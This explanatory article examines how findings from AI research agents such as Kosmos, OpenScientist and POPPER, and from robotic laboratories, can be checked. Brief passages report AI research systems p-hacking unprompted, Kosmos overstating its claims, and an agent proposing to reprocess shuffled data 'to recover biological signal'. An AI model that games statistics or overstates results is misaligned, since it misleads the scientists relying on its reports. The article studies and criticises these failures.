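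In one of POPPER's mistakes, a single bad test decided the outcome. The design agent proposed checking whether genetic variants near the gene *RAB39A* affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The agent that ran the test checked only whether variants affect *RAB39A*'s own activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell that may not make interleukin-2. The highly significant p-value was not evidence that *RAB39A* regulates interleukin-2, but POPPER accepted the hypothesis. With a threshold of 10, a single p-value of 0.0025 or less is enough for POPPER to accept a hypothesis.

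When Huang and colleagues classified 128 of POPPER's failures, mostly with the help of a language model, they found no p-hacking. But Thomas and colleagues cite two studies in which AI research systems p-hacked often and without being told to. POPPER had less opportunity to p-hack because its design agent chose each test before anyone looked at the data for that test.

As with any test, the share of accepted hypotheses that are true also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. If 1 in 100 were true, then at the rates measured for interleukin-2, only about 7 percent of the accepted hypotheses would be true.

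POPPER has so far worked only with existing data, but e-values would also suit a wet lab that decides after each plate whether to run another. E-values would not correct a mistake that every plate shares. If the solvent slows the yeast's growth and the control contains no solvent, three plates with p = 0.01 each would give a combined e-value of 125 in favour of an effect that compound X does not have.

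## How is a finding drawn from existing data checked?

Correcting for the number of tests does not help if the agent mixed up the samples before it ran any of them, so a finding in computational biology needs other checks. The table lists five, from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the agent's code on the same data | Reported numbers that the code does not produce | Mistakes in the code itself |
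| Redo the analysis without seeing the code | Coding errors and mixed-up samples | Faults in the data, which both analyses share |
| Compare the result with a null model | Patterns that chance would often produce | Real patterns with the wrong explanation |
| Test the claim on data the agent never saw | Patterns that exist only in the first dataset | Biases that both datasets share |
| Run a new experiment | Correlations mistaken for causes | Faults in the new experiment |

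Rerunning an analysis may take minutes, while an experiment may take months. The stronger checks often catch errors that a weaker one would have found. For example, a claim based on mixed-up samples will usually fail on new data. But that failure won't show what went wrong, so it is still worth starting with the quicker checks.

### Rerunning the code

OpenScientist is an open-source agent from Washington University in St. Louis and partner institutions. In *OpenScientist*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) gave the agent data on 325 people from a study of blood tests for Alzheimer's disease. They checked every script it wrote and found that all the reported results matched the scripts.

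Some of the agent's runs still contained serious errors that a rerun would not have caught, because the same code would have given the same wrong answers. The agent read blank cells as zeros, so it counted people with no brain-scan result as free of amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. It also counted duplicate records as separate people, and it used a cut-off from the literature instead of the one the study had fixed in advance.

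The team ran the analysis ten times, rewording the agent's instructions and cleaning the data as problems appeared. The final run picked the same best blood marker as a separate human analysis. This agreement is encouraging, but a laboratory that runs the agent only once should not expect the same accuracy.

### Redoing the analysis: 102 statements from Kosmos

Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, which employs several of Robin's developers. Given a dataset and a research goal, it works for up to 12 hours and writes reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers, far more than most users would read.

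Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, asked expert scientists to mark each of 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted. For statements about data, the experts wrote their own analyses. They could read the report but did not see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
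|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

This check can catch errors that a rerun would miss, as one refuted statement shows. Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in the brains of one group of mice. The expert found only a weak, non-significant correlation and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values of some mice. With five or six mice in the group (the paper gives both numbers), a few misplaced values can easily create a strong correlation.

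A typical Kosmos discovery contains about 25 claims. At 79 percent accuracy, about five of them would be wrong, and the report would not show which ones.

The 102 statements are less informative than 102 independent ones would be, because statements from one report share a dataset and often share earlier steps. Edison Scientific chose the three reports as representative and wrote the grading rules, which did not require numbers to match exactly. When an expert answered "unsure", the company reviewed the answer, clarified the statement if it seemed unclear, and asked for a definite verdict. These choices may have raised the score. Errors by the experts could have lowered it, and the paper does not mention two experts grading the same statement.

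### Why interpretation did worst

For interpretations, the experts did no analysis. They assumed that the results quoted with each statement were correct and judged only whether the statement followed from them. The 57.9 percent accuracy rate therefore doesn't account for errors in the results. If an interpretation depends on one data statement and the two kinds of error are independent, both will be right about half the time (0.855 × 0.579 = 0.495).

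One of Kosmos's refuted interpretations was that the brain remodels its cell membranes to cope with cold. The evidence was that polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0 percent of one class of membrane fats in the brains of cooled mice and 30.0 percent in mice kept warm. But the control mice, at 30.6 percent, did not differ significantly from either group, and the expert doubted that such a small difference would affect how a membrane works.

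One interpretation that held up involved two other substances, which rose only in the cooled mice. The researchers had cooled these mice by activating certain neurons, and Kosmos attributed the rise to temperature rather than to the neurons. This was reasonable because the researchers had activated the same neurons in the warm mice, which ruled out the activation as the explanation.

Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos confuses statistical significance with scientific importance, and the evaluators found that it tends to overstate its claims. A lack of feedback may also contribute, since faulty code often crashes but an overstated explanation causes no similar error.

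With only 19 interpretations, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 34 to 80 percent. The gap between interpretation and data analysis is probably real (p is about 0.02, treating the statements as independent). The experts did not grade any human papers by the same rules, so we don't know whether Kosmos interprets results worse than people do.

### When a second analysis disagrees

If two analyses of the same data disagree, either could be wrong. BixBench3, also from Edison Scientific, gives some idea of how often an agent would be at fault. In this benchmark, 13 models redid 20 published studies. The models received detailed instructions on methods and had to produce 138 results files, such as tables of genes whose activity had changed.

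Koch and colleagues scored each file by multiplying several measures of agreement with the published version. If an agent scores 0.95 for listing the right genes, 1 for the right samples and 0.80 for the values, the file gets 0.95 × 1 × 0.80 = 0.76, which is below the pass mark of 0.80. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed an average of 48 percent of the files in each study, and three others passed 46 or 47 percent.

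These scores may be too harsh. The pass mark is the average score of files that experts considered faithful to the original, so some faithful files must have scored below it. The experts also rated only 25 files, all from one model. Claude Opus 5 came seventh largely because it broke formatting rules in three studies, for instance by renaming columns. Without those three studies it would have almost tied for first place.

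In other ways the test was easier than real research, because the agents did not have to choose a method. The test did not include OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so the best current agents may do better.

Models scored much lower on studies with more data, averaging 10 percent on those with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data and at least 34 percent on smaller ones. They passed 30 percent of the files made directly from raw data, 44 percent of those made one step later, and 24 percent of those made after that. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors build up over long analyses. That would explain the drop to 24 percent, but not why the first rate is lower than the second.

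Given these pass rates, a second agent's failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence against it. Close agreement between the two agents is stronger evidence for the result, because unrelated mistakes rarely give the same numbers. However, two copies of one model may well make the same mistake. Repeating a study is fairly cheap, at an average of $43, and takes 6.8 hours on average.

### Would random genes have done as well?

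Suppose an agent reports that the average activity of 12 genes predicts which cancer patients will relapse. A checker can use a null model, which simulates what the data would show if the claimed effect did not exist, to test whether these genes predict relapse better than randomly chosen ones. The checker draws 999 random sets of 12 genes from the same data and scores each set in the same way. If 40 of them predict relapse at least as well as the agent's set, the empirical p-value is (40 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.041. The added 1 counts the agent's own set and prevents a p-value of zero when no random set does as well.

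In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), who work outside Edison Scientific, applied this kind of test to three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology. They left out the added 1, but this makes little difference with 5,000 or more random draws.

| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random genes or sets that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA-damage genes predicts how strongly the protein p53 responds to radiation | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% |
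| *OGT* activity predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% |
| *CDO1* activity predicts how far radiation turns up another group | The same 16 | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% |
| A 12-gene score predicts the return of prostate cancer | 248 patients | Concordance of 0.613 | 1.7% |

Nusrat and Nusrat count one supported discovery (*CDO1*), one uncertain result (the 12-gene score) and one false result (the p53 claim). They leave out *OGT*, which was part of the same hypothesis as *CDO1* but did no better than many random genes.

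Calling the p53 claim false is too strong, because data from four cell lines could hardly have supported it even if it were true. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match would give a p-value of 2/24, or 0.08, in an ordinary rank test. Kosmos's mistake was presenting the pattern as a finding.

The support for *CDO1* is weaker than it looks. In a dataset of 20,000 genes, about 78 fall in the top 0.39 percent. If Kosmos searched all 20,000 and chose one of the best, its choice was bound to beat most random genes. A fairer test against chance would shuffle the cell lines' responses many times, rerun the same search each time, and count how often the best gene reached a correlation of 0.70. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that the literature may have guided Kosmos to *CDO1*, which would reduce the problem. They also acknowledge that they tested the claims on the same data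 Kosmos had used.

The prostate score's concordance of 0.613 means that, of two patients, the one with the higher score relapses first about 61 percent of the time. By hazard ratio, a second measure, 37 percent of random gene sets did at least as well as the score, so Nusrat and Nusrat call the result ambiguous. Random sets can predict relapse because many genes track how fast cells divide. But a hazard ratio also depends on the scale of the score, and the paper does not mention putting the scores on a common scale, so the hazard ratio comparison may favor either the prostate score or the random sets.

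Nusrat and Nusrat accept an objection that applies to all these comparisons, which is that genes are not interchangeable. The activity of genes in the same pathway tends to rise and fall together, so the average of 12 such genes can vary a lot between patients, while the variations in 12 unrelated genes largely cancel out. The agent's set might therefore beat random sets only because its genes are related. Random sets can also include genes that are barely active in the tissue, which makes those sets easy to beat. A better null model would draw sets that match the agent's in typical activity and in how closely the genes vary together.

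Another null model keeps the genes and shuffles the patients' outcomes to test whether the score has any link to relapse. A score that only tracks cell division would pass this test but might do no better than random gene sets, so both tests are worth running.

### Data the agent never saw

Roberts and colleagues also had OpenScientist predict survival from blood proteins in 500 people aged 18 to 99. The agent had to build its model on half of them and make it as accurate as possible on the other half. The model's concordance was 0.796, compared with 0.615 for age and sex alone. That baseline looks low for such a wide age range, so its weakness may explain part of the gain. The agent also had the data for both halves, so it could have tuned the model to the test half.

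*Nature Medicine* published a later version of the study on 16 November 2026. Frontier's summary of the paper, *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026), reports two new tests. In one, the model also predicted survival in a hidden evaluation cohort, people whose data the developers had kept from the agent so that the agent could not tune the model to fit them. In the other, the agent's analysis of protein data agreed with a human analysis in a blinded comparison planned in advance.

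A separate cohort can also test explanations. The agent OpenScientist had formed four hypotheses about multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, from 99 samples. Roberts and colleagues then gave it two versions of another dataset with 162 samples. One was intact, and the other had the disease stages shuffled among the samples, which the agent was not told. It found support for three of the hypotheses in the intact data and none in the shuffled data.

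Roberts and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent can tell signal from noise. To some extent it can, but the shuffled data still produced 582 genes that seemed to differ between stages, compared with 6,653 in the intact data. In 40 percent of the comparisons, the shuffled data produced more than 50 such genes. A proper correction for multiple tests should usually leave none in shuffled data, so the agent's statistics were probably too lenient. The preprint lists incomplete rejection of hypotheses in randomised data as a limitation.

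The shuffled data also cast doubt on one of the study's biological conclusions. The agent first hypothesized that the critical change comes between the two precursor stages of myeloma. It rejected this hypothesis with both the real and the shuffled data because the largest change came one stage earlier, between healthy cells and the earliest precursor. Roberts and colleagues call this a genuine biological insight, but a pattern that remains after shuffling is unlikely to be biological. It may come from unequal group sizes, since a comparison with more samples can detect more genes.

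The agent noticed that the shuffled data had an unusually weak signal and suggested processing them differently "to recover biological signal". There was no signal to recover, so following that advice would have amounted to p-hacking.

Kosmos's developers used outside data to test a claim about ageing neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early. Kosmos had found that these neurons make less flippase as they age. Flippases are enzymes that keep a certain fat on the inner side of the cell membrane. When the fat reaches the outside, it signals the brain's immune cells to eat the neuron. Kosmos proposed that this process makes the neurons vulnerable.

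Mitchener and colleagues first had their own data-analysis agent test the claim five times on the original data, and all five runs supported it. This is weak support, because Kosmos uses the same kind of agent and the prompt stated the expected answer. Mouse data from another research group showed the same changes, but smaller. In data from human brains, four of five runs supported the claim. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the first dataset. However, all three datasets measured RNA, which shows how active genes are, and none showed whether the fat had moved or any neuron had been eaten.

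### Errors particular to biological data

Laboratories process samples in batches, and each batch may have its own reagents, machine settings and staff. Suppose a laboratory measures all its treated yeast on Monday and all its untreated yeast on Tuesday. A difference between the two days, known as a batch effect, will look like an effect of the treatment. If each batch contains both groups, software can estimate the batch effect and remove it. Otherwise no analysis of that dataset can separate the treatment from the day. Shuffling the labels won't expose the problem either, because the two groups' measurements do differ.

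Leakage, where information from the test samples reaches the model during training, can happen even when no animal or patient is in both the training and test sets. For example, an agent might use a whole dataset to choose the 50 genes that best separate sick people from healthy ones, and only then split the data into training and test halves. Because the agent used the test half to choose the genes, the model can look accurate even on random data.

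A wrong reference genome can produce results that look normal. Sequencing machines read short fragments of DNA or RNA, and software matches them to a standard genome, called the reference. Position numbers differ between versions of the reference, so an agent that takes positions from one version and gene names from another may credit a result to the wrong gene. Koch and colleagues include wrong references under "method misconfigured", a label that was less common among the lowest-scoring runs. They suggest that these runs often broke down before they could make such a mistake, so an analysis that finishes smoothly may still contain a misconfigured method.

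Checking the data against known biology is an easy way to test for some of these errors. A sample labelled male should show activity from genes on the Y chromosome, and a yeast strain that lacks a gene should show no activity from it. If the data don't match these expectations, someone may have swapped the labels or used the wrong reference.

Cell type can confound a finding because most tissue samples contain many kinds of cell. A sample from a diseased brain that has lost neurons will show less activity from neuron genes, even if the surviving neurons are unchanged. An agent could wrongly report that the disease switches those genes off.

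Measuring cells one at a time avoids much of this problem but makes it easy to overstate the sample size. In another OpenScientist study, many neurons came from only eight donors, and the analysis did not properly account for the similarity between cells from the same person. The agent also based part of its explanation on the gene *TMEM175* because the difference in the gene's activity was statistically significant, but that difference was only about 1 percent, and almost any difference is statistically significant with enough cells.

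BixBench3's failure labels are too broad to show how often agents make each of these mistakes.

### What only an experiment can settle

An agent can analyse data correctly and still mistake a correlation for a cause. Kosmos made a related error with the cooled mice when it ruled out one way of making certain molecules based on their amounts. The data gave the amounts at a single moment, and an amount can rise because cells make more of a molecule or use less of it. Mitchener and colleagues accept that the conclusion is not definitive. Roberts and colleagues found a similar confusion of amounts with rates in instructions that OpenScientist uses.

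Genetic data can sometimes provide evidence about causes without a new experiment. Kosmos used Mendelian randomisation to find evidence that a blood protein, SOD2, may reduce scarring in the heart. This method compares people who inherited gene variants that raise the protein with people who inherited variants that lower it. Chance largely determines who inherits which variant, so a person's later diet or illness cannot explain the difference between the groups. But the method assumes that the variants affect the heart only through SOD2. Mitchener and colleagues validated the result by repeating the analysis on the same dataset, which would not reveal whether that assumption is wrong.

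"Validated" can therefore mean very different things, so a reader needs to know which check a finding described this way has passed. Ai2, a research institute, uses the word for an immune signal that its AutoDiscovery system helped find in a type of breast cancer. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* uses the more cautious term "research leads" for what its agents found in data from millions of brain cells.

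To test the flippase claim, researchers could restore the enzymes in the neurons of ageing mice and compare them with untreated mice of the same age. If the treated mice lost fewer neurons, the loss of flippases would probably be a cause of neuron loss. If both groups lost neurons at the same rate, the RNA pattern could still be real, but it might be a side effect of ageing. The treatment might also have failed to restore enough of the enzymes, so the researchers would have to measure enzyme levels too.

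## How is a measurement from a robotic laboratory checked?

A new experiment can settle a question about existing data only if its own measurements are sound. A robot rarely miscounts wells, but it may continue after a failed step that a person at the bench would have noticed. Most checks on its measurements therefore use extra samples and repeats, chosen so that their results would look wrong if a step had failed.

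### Failures without an error message

At the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, a jammed rack or a spilled sample halts the run and alerts a graduate student, who can log in remotely and look through the cameras, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Other faults let the run continue. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination, sample mix-ups and ambiguous protocols among the problems that can ruin a sound plan.

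For example, if the well that holds compound X runs low, the pipette may draw air while the robot's log shows a normal transfer.

| What goes wrong | How it misleads | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The pipette draws air or delivers too little | A working compound looks inert | Positive controls that the robot dispenses itself; a dye, balance or pressure sensor |
| Contamination | Signal appears where there should be none | Negative controls without DNA, cells or compound |
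| Swapped samples or a rotated plate | Results belong to the wrong treatment | Barcodes; controls in an asymmetric pattern |
| Instrument drift | Later plates differ from earlier ones | Calibration against a known standard on every plate |
| Evaporation at the plate's edges | Outer wells differ from inner ones | A randomised layout |
| An ambiguous protocol | Two laboratories run different experiments | Explicit units and limits, checked before the run |
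| An unusual culture | One culture decides the result | Biological replicates |
| Expectations about the result | The analyst drops inconvenient wells | Blinded readout |
| The sample mimics the signal | A compound that clouds the liquid looks like growth | A second assay that works on a different principle |

A control tests only the steps it goes through. If a person adds the growth-stopping drug by hand, the result can show that the yeast and the drug work as expected, but it doesn't test the robot. Even a control that the robot dispenses would not reveal an empty source well for X. Detecting that requires a check on the transfer itself, such as weighing the dispensed liquid, since 100 microlitres of water should weigh about 0.1 grams.

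Evaporation is easy to overlook because it depends on a well's position on the plate. In a standard 96-well plate, the 36 edge wells dry out faster than the others. Laboratories often put their controls in the outer columns for convenience, so the controls may dry out more than the samples. A random layout spreads the effect over both groups, so that evaporation no longer favours one of them. This adds noise, and the experiment may need more replicates. A robot can follow a random layout as easily as an ordered one, provided the plate map is correct.

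Blinding matters even when a machine takes the readings, because an agent may still decide which wells to exclude. Coded labels can hide the treatments from the agent until it has finished choosing which wells to exclude.

A protocol can be ambiguous even when it gives exact numbers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experiment-as-Code Labs* that some centrifuges are set in revolutions per minute and others in multiples of gravity. The force depends on both the rotor's size and its speed. At 3,000 revolutions per minute, it is about 1,000 times gravity for a sample 10 centimetres from the axis and 2,000 times for one at 20 centimetres. Yang and colleagues propose that agents write experiments in a standard code, which software checks against each laboratory's equipment before translating it into machine commands. They tried this in a battery laboratory.

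### Reading the code and watching the pipette

Pipetting robots that cost $100,000 to $300,000 can detect a failed transfer by measuring the pressure in each tip. The Opentrons OT-2, a cheaper robot that many academic laboratories use, has no pressure sensor. Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) built two checks for this robot, described in *AEGIS*.

The first is a language model that reads the robot's code before a run and checks it against 22 written rules. One rule requires the robot to change pipette tips between a DNA sample and the control that should contain no DNA. The team tested five models on 24 protocols, 13 of which contained a planted error. Every model found all 13, with or without the rules. The rules reduced false alarms from between three and eight per model to between one and three. Two of the 11 supposedly correct protocols, taken from tutorials, contained a real tip-reuse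 error. The planted errors were familiar kinds, so the models may miss more unusual ones.

The second check uses a camera to compare the tip's appearance with how it looks in normal transfers. It did much worse, flagging 23 of 36 planted failures but also six of the ten normal wells. At that threshold, an alarm was therefore weak evidence of a failure, although ten normal wells are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and a better threshold might help. In live runs, the team also had a vision model inspect every well. It caught all ten short deliveries of red or yellow dye but only one of five short deliveries of water, which is as clear as many biological reagents.

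General-purpose models have also done poorly with video of people at the bench. Cong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *LabOS* that leading models scored about 2 out of 5 at spotting errors. A model the team trained on laboratory videos exceeded 90 percent accuracy on recordings held back from training. Today's general-purpose models may well do better than the ones tested.

### Scoring an assay by its controls

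Before screening many compounds, a laboratory needs to know whether its assay can tell a working compound from a useless one. The usual score is called Z′ (pronounced "Z prime"):

Z′ = 1 − 3(σp + σn) / |μp − μn|

Here μp and μn are the average readings of the positive and negative controls, and σp and σn are their standard deviations. Suppose untreated yeast averages 100 units of growth, yeast given the growth-stopping drug averages 20, and both standard deviations are 5. Then Z′ = 1 − 3(5 + 5)/80 = 0.625.

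The formula expresses the gap between the two groups as a fraction of the distance between their averages. Nearly all untreated wells will read above 85, three standard deviations below their average, and nearly all stopped wells will read below 35. The gap is therefore 50 units, which gives a score of 0.625. A perfect assay would score 1, and screeners usually want at least 0.5. If both standard deviations rose to 10, the score would fall to 0.25.

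Z′ is calculated only from the controls, so it would still be 0.625 if the robot had delivered none of the test compounds. It is also a poor guide to whether the assay can detect weak effects. A compound that lowers growth from 100 to 90 is only two standard deviations below the untreated average, and about 23 of every 1,000 harmless compounds would give a reading that low by chance.

Z′ can also be imprecise. If a laboratory estimates a standard deviation of 5 from only four wells, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true value runs from about 3 to 19. And if all the controls sit in one column, Z′ cannot reveal a problem on the far side of the plate.

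A high Z′ also does not show that the assay measures what the agent is using it to measure. A plate reader that measures cloudiness will separate growing yeast from yeast that has stopped growing very well, but a compound that forms a fine powder in the medium will also look like growth. Running the plate reader again would not expose this error, but spreading a drop of each culture on a fresh dish and counting the colonies would, because powder does not form colonies.

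### Why the best of many readings is too good

Picking the best of 20 runs inflates the result, and picking from more candidates inflates it further. If an agent tests 1,000 equally good recipes whose readings average 100, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 10, the highest reading will be about 132. The agent may then report a 32 percent improvement that does not exist.

In practice, some recipes are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If the true yields have a standard deviation of 5 and the noise is still 10, the highest reading will be about 136, but the recipe that produced it will have a true yield of only about 107 on average. Measuring each recipe four times and taking the mean halves the noise. With 1,000 equal recipes, the highest mean would then be about 116, which is still too high.

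The remedy is to measure the top candidates again and judge them only by the new readings. If all 1,000 recipes are equal, the top 20 will average 100 on the retest. Averaging the new readings with the old ones would keep part of the lucky error. Choosing the best of the 20 after the retest brings back a smaller version of the problem, because with four new readings per recipe, the winner would average about 109 instead of 100. A final set of readings, taken after the laboratory has chosen one recipe, gives an unbiased estimate.

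These repeats need new plates, new well positions and preferably new batches of reagents. Otherwise a recipe that ranked first because it was in a favourable well may rank first again for the same reason.

### The OpenAI and Ginkgo protein recipe

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs a cloud laboratory in Boston, carried out a large search of this kind. They used GPT-5 to look for cheaper ways to make a green fluorescent protein by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. OpenAI reports more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates, while the scientific paper by Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports 29,527 on 480 plates over six months.

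GPT-5 designed the recipes, interpreted the results and wrote notebook entries. Robots mixed the ingredients, incubated them and measured the glow. People chose the goal, prepared the reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, and fixed problems. GPT-5 noted early on that replicates on the same plate varied by more than 40 percent. Staff reformulated several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17 percent.

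Before each run, a program checked the design's plate layout, controls, number of replicates and volumes. It worked well for checking whether the robots could carry out the design. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team later found only two plates with fundamental design flaws. One flaw came from a unit-conversion bug in GPT-5's code, which left only two sugars, glucose and ribose, in recipes that a robot could still mix.

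Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that GPT-5 once included so many reagents that it specified a negative volume of water. Staff ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger total volume. This was a sensible fix, but it diluted the ingredients, so anyone analysing the results would need to know about it.

Each plate held 78 recipes in four wells each. The remaining wells held positive and negative controls and known amounts of purified protein, which let the team convert brightness into grams. The team then picked a varied set of top recipes and tested them again, by robot in 96-well plates and by hand in small tubes. The headline result comes from the tests in tubes. The table shows the published benchmark and three of the six finalists.

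| Recipe | Cost per gram in tubes | Yield in tubes (grams per litre) | Yield in 384-well plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark | $698 | 2.39 | About 0.25 |
| Cheapest finalist | $422 | 3.04 | 0.29 |
| Third cheapest | $430 | 3.04 | 0.72 |
| Sixth cheapest | $470 | 2.75 | 0.53 |

The retests guard against choosing a recipe because of one lucky reading. They also show that results from the robots' small wells poorly predicted the final ranking, because the recipe that was cheapest in tubes had the lowest yield of all six finalists in the 384-well plates. Smith and colleagues attribute the higher yields in tubes mostly to better access to oxygen. With four tubes per recipe, the uncertainty in the cheapest recipe's cost is about $20, which is too large to rank it above the third cheapest but far too small to explain its lead over the benchmark.

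The 40 percent saving comes from cheaper ingredients and a higher yield. The figures imply that the cost of ingredients for a litre fell 23 percent, from $1,676 to about $1,283, while the yield rose 27 percent. Together, these changes reduce the ingredient cost per unit of product to about 60 percent of its earlier level (0.77 / 1.27 ≈ 0.60). This figure excludes the cost of the robots, the staff and the thousands of less successful recipes.

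The benchmark figures come from a paper from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, so the headline result compares measurements from two laboratories. Smith and colleagues applied Jewett's ingredient prices to both recipes, which makes the costs comparable. But during the project Ginkgo also improved its bacterial extract and switched to a different DNA template. A better extract at the same assumed price would lower the cost per gram even if the recipe were no better. The cleanest test would be to run both recipes side by side with the same batch of extract and DNA.

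It is also hard to say how much of the gain is due to GPT-5. The biggest improvement came in the fourth of the six rounds. Buntz notes that GPT-5 had by then gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and Jewett's preprint, and that the better extract and DNA arrived in the same round. Jewett called the final recipe "broadly similar" to his. But GPT-5 had proposed one of the preprint's central savings, replacing an expensive set of building blocks with a cheaper one, before it had access to the preprint.

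### Google's live model of the bench

OpenAI and Ginkgo's program checked each design against fixed limits. VERID, which Google introduced in October 2026, checks commands against the current state of the bench. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes the software as keeping a live digital model of every plate, well and pipette tip, including how much liquid each well should contain.

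Before each run, VERID copies the model and carries out the agent's commands on the copy. It rejects commands that would draw from an empty well, overfill a well or pipette into a plate with its lid on. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so VERID rejected the command and the agent used seven tips. During the run, VERID stores video, action logs and snapshots of the model, all timestamped from the same clock.

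The simulation tracks volumes, tips and positions, so it cannot predict every problem that occurs with real liquids. It did not detect two errors, and repetition alone would not have revealed either.

In the first, an agent had to dilute dyes to half strength eleven times in a row. For three of the four dyes, each step diluted them by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5. At a factor of 1.45 per step, the dye in the last well would be 60 times weaker than in the first, instead of 2,048 times. If the wells had held a drug, the lowest dose would have been more than 30 times stronger than its label. The agent suspected poor mixing. A person then watched the side-view video and saw that the tips were touching the bottom of the wells, where they drew dense dye back up and sometimes became partly blocked. With the tips 1.5 millimetres higher and more thorough mixing, each step diluted the dyes by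 a factor of 1.92 to 1.99.

The second error came from the workaround with seven tips. After those seven had mixed the dye in the trough, the eighth gave readings 28 to 47 percent lower than the rest and looked faulty. The agent repeated the procedure, leaving the first tip out of the mixing instead of the eighth, and the first tip then gave the low reading. The low readings were correct, and the others were too high because mixing had coated the inside of those seven tips with dye, which added about 4.9 microlitres to an intended 12. Averaging all eight tips would have hidden the only correct measurement.

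Delley and colleagues also gave agents a blind test, in which they had to work out the composition of unknown dye mixtures using only a camera. A separate plate reader that the agents could not consult supplied the correct answers. In a second challenge, with notes from the first, the error score fell from 307 to 58 for agents that could see results partway through, but rose slightly, from 142 to 162, for those that had to commit to a single experiment. These are single attempts on different mixtures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

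All three tests used food dye and water. Cells can die, clump or become infected, and a camera that tracks dye would miss most of these problems.

### The hits that stuck to everything

Google Research's post announcing VERID, *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, also links to a second paper, *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*. In it, agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a chosen protein, and people did the lab work. One target was myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle.

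The team attached myoglobin to magnetic beads, mixed the beads with about 1,000 candidate DNA strands, washed away the unbound DNA and sequenced what remained. A strand that became more common had apparently bound. In the first round, many of the successful candidates were G-quadruplexes, compact folds made of four strands or segments of DNA, so the agents designed more of them for the second round.

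In the raw data, the share of all candidates that became at least twice as common rose from 6.5 to 12.4 percent. But the team had also tested the candidates on bare beads with no myoglobin. After a correction for sticking to the beads, the success rate among newly designed myoglobin candidates fell from 10.2 to 3.7 percent. The two sets of percentages cover different groups of candidates, but only the uncorrected set shows an improvement.

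Strands that the agents had designed for other proteins served as a further control. In the second round, 72 of 517 such strands (13.9 percent) bound to the myoglobin beads, compared with 17 of 183 strands designed for myoglobin (9.3 percent). Designing a strand for myoglobin had therefore not made it more likely to bind. An agent, working from the raw counts without human help, traced the problem to G-quadruplexes, which stick to many surfaces and made up 97 percent of the cross-reactive strands.

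The agents switched mostly to other shapes, and in the third round the corrected success rate rose to 33.5 percent. Among the strands that bound to myoglobin, the share designed for it rose from 19 to 72 percent. Part of that rise may have occurred because the third round included proportionally more myoglobin designs. None of the 53 random strands used as negative controls passed.

The team included four published myoglobin aptamers, but none bound in this assay, so the myoglobin results still lack a positive control. The team also has no second assay for myoglobin. For its other main target, the clotting protein thrombin, it tested eight strands individually, using fluorescence instead of sequencing. Six bound, and signal strength closely followed the original ranking. But that test also used beads, so it was only partly independent.

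A second operator repeated the third-round screen, and the two operators agreed on 90 percent of the myoglobin candidates before the bead correction. This shows that the procedure is consistent, but it doesn't rule out false positives from strands that stick to the beads, because those strands would do so for both operators.

### When the product itself is in dispute

Sometimes the robots work correctly and experts still disagree about what they made. The best-known case comes from materials science. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, the A-Lab's team reported that the laboratory had made 41 new materials, out of 58 targets, in a matter of days without human help.

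Scientific American reports that outside researchers questioned whether the A-Lab's materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and that the paper was later corrected. They objected to how the materials were identified. The A-Lab bakes mixed powders and then scans the product with X-rays, which scatter in a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compares this pattern with those expected for candidate materials. A close match is good evidence, but a known material can be mistaken for a new one if the two have very similar patterns. This can happen when the same metals sit in a regular order in one material and at random in the other.

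In the A-Lab's defence, its robots also did mix, bake and scan the samples, and used each result to choose what to try next. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the laboratory, says its purpose is partly to find better materials and partly to learn whether an AI can act like a scientist. A mislabelled product counts heavily against the first aim and less against the second, although scientists are also expected to know what they have made.

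Setty and colleagues still cite the original count, 41 out of 58, as a reminder that a robot can finish its run even when the experiment fails. Their point is sound, but all 41 disputed identifications count as successes in that figure.

More runs on the same equipment would only repeat the match. A method that measures something else might settle the dispute, such as a chemical analysis of the product or a sharper X-ray scan interpreted by an expert who doesn't know the intended target. If a biology agent claims to have made a new molecule, the equivalent would be to determine the molecule's structure directly as well as check its mass, because different molecules can have exactly the same mass.

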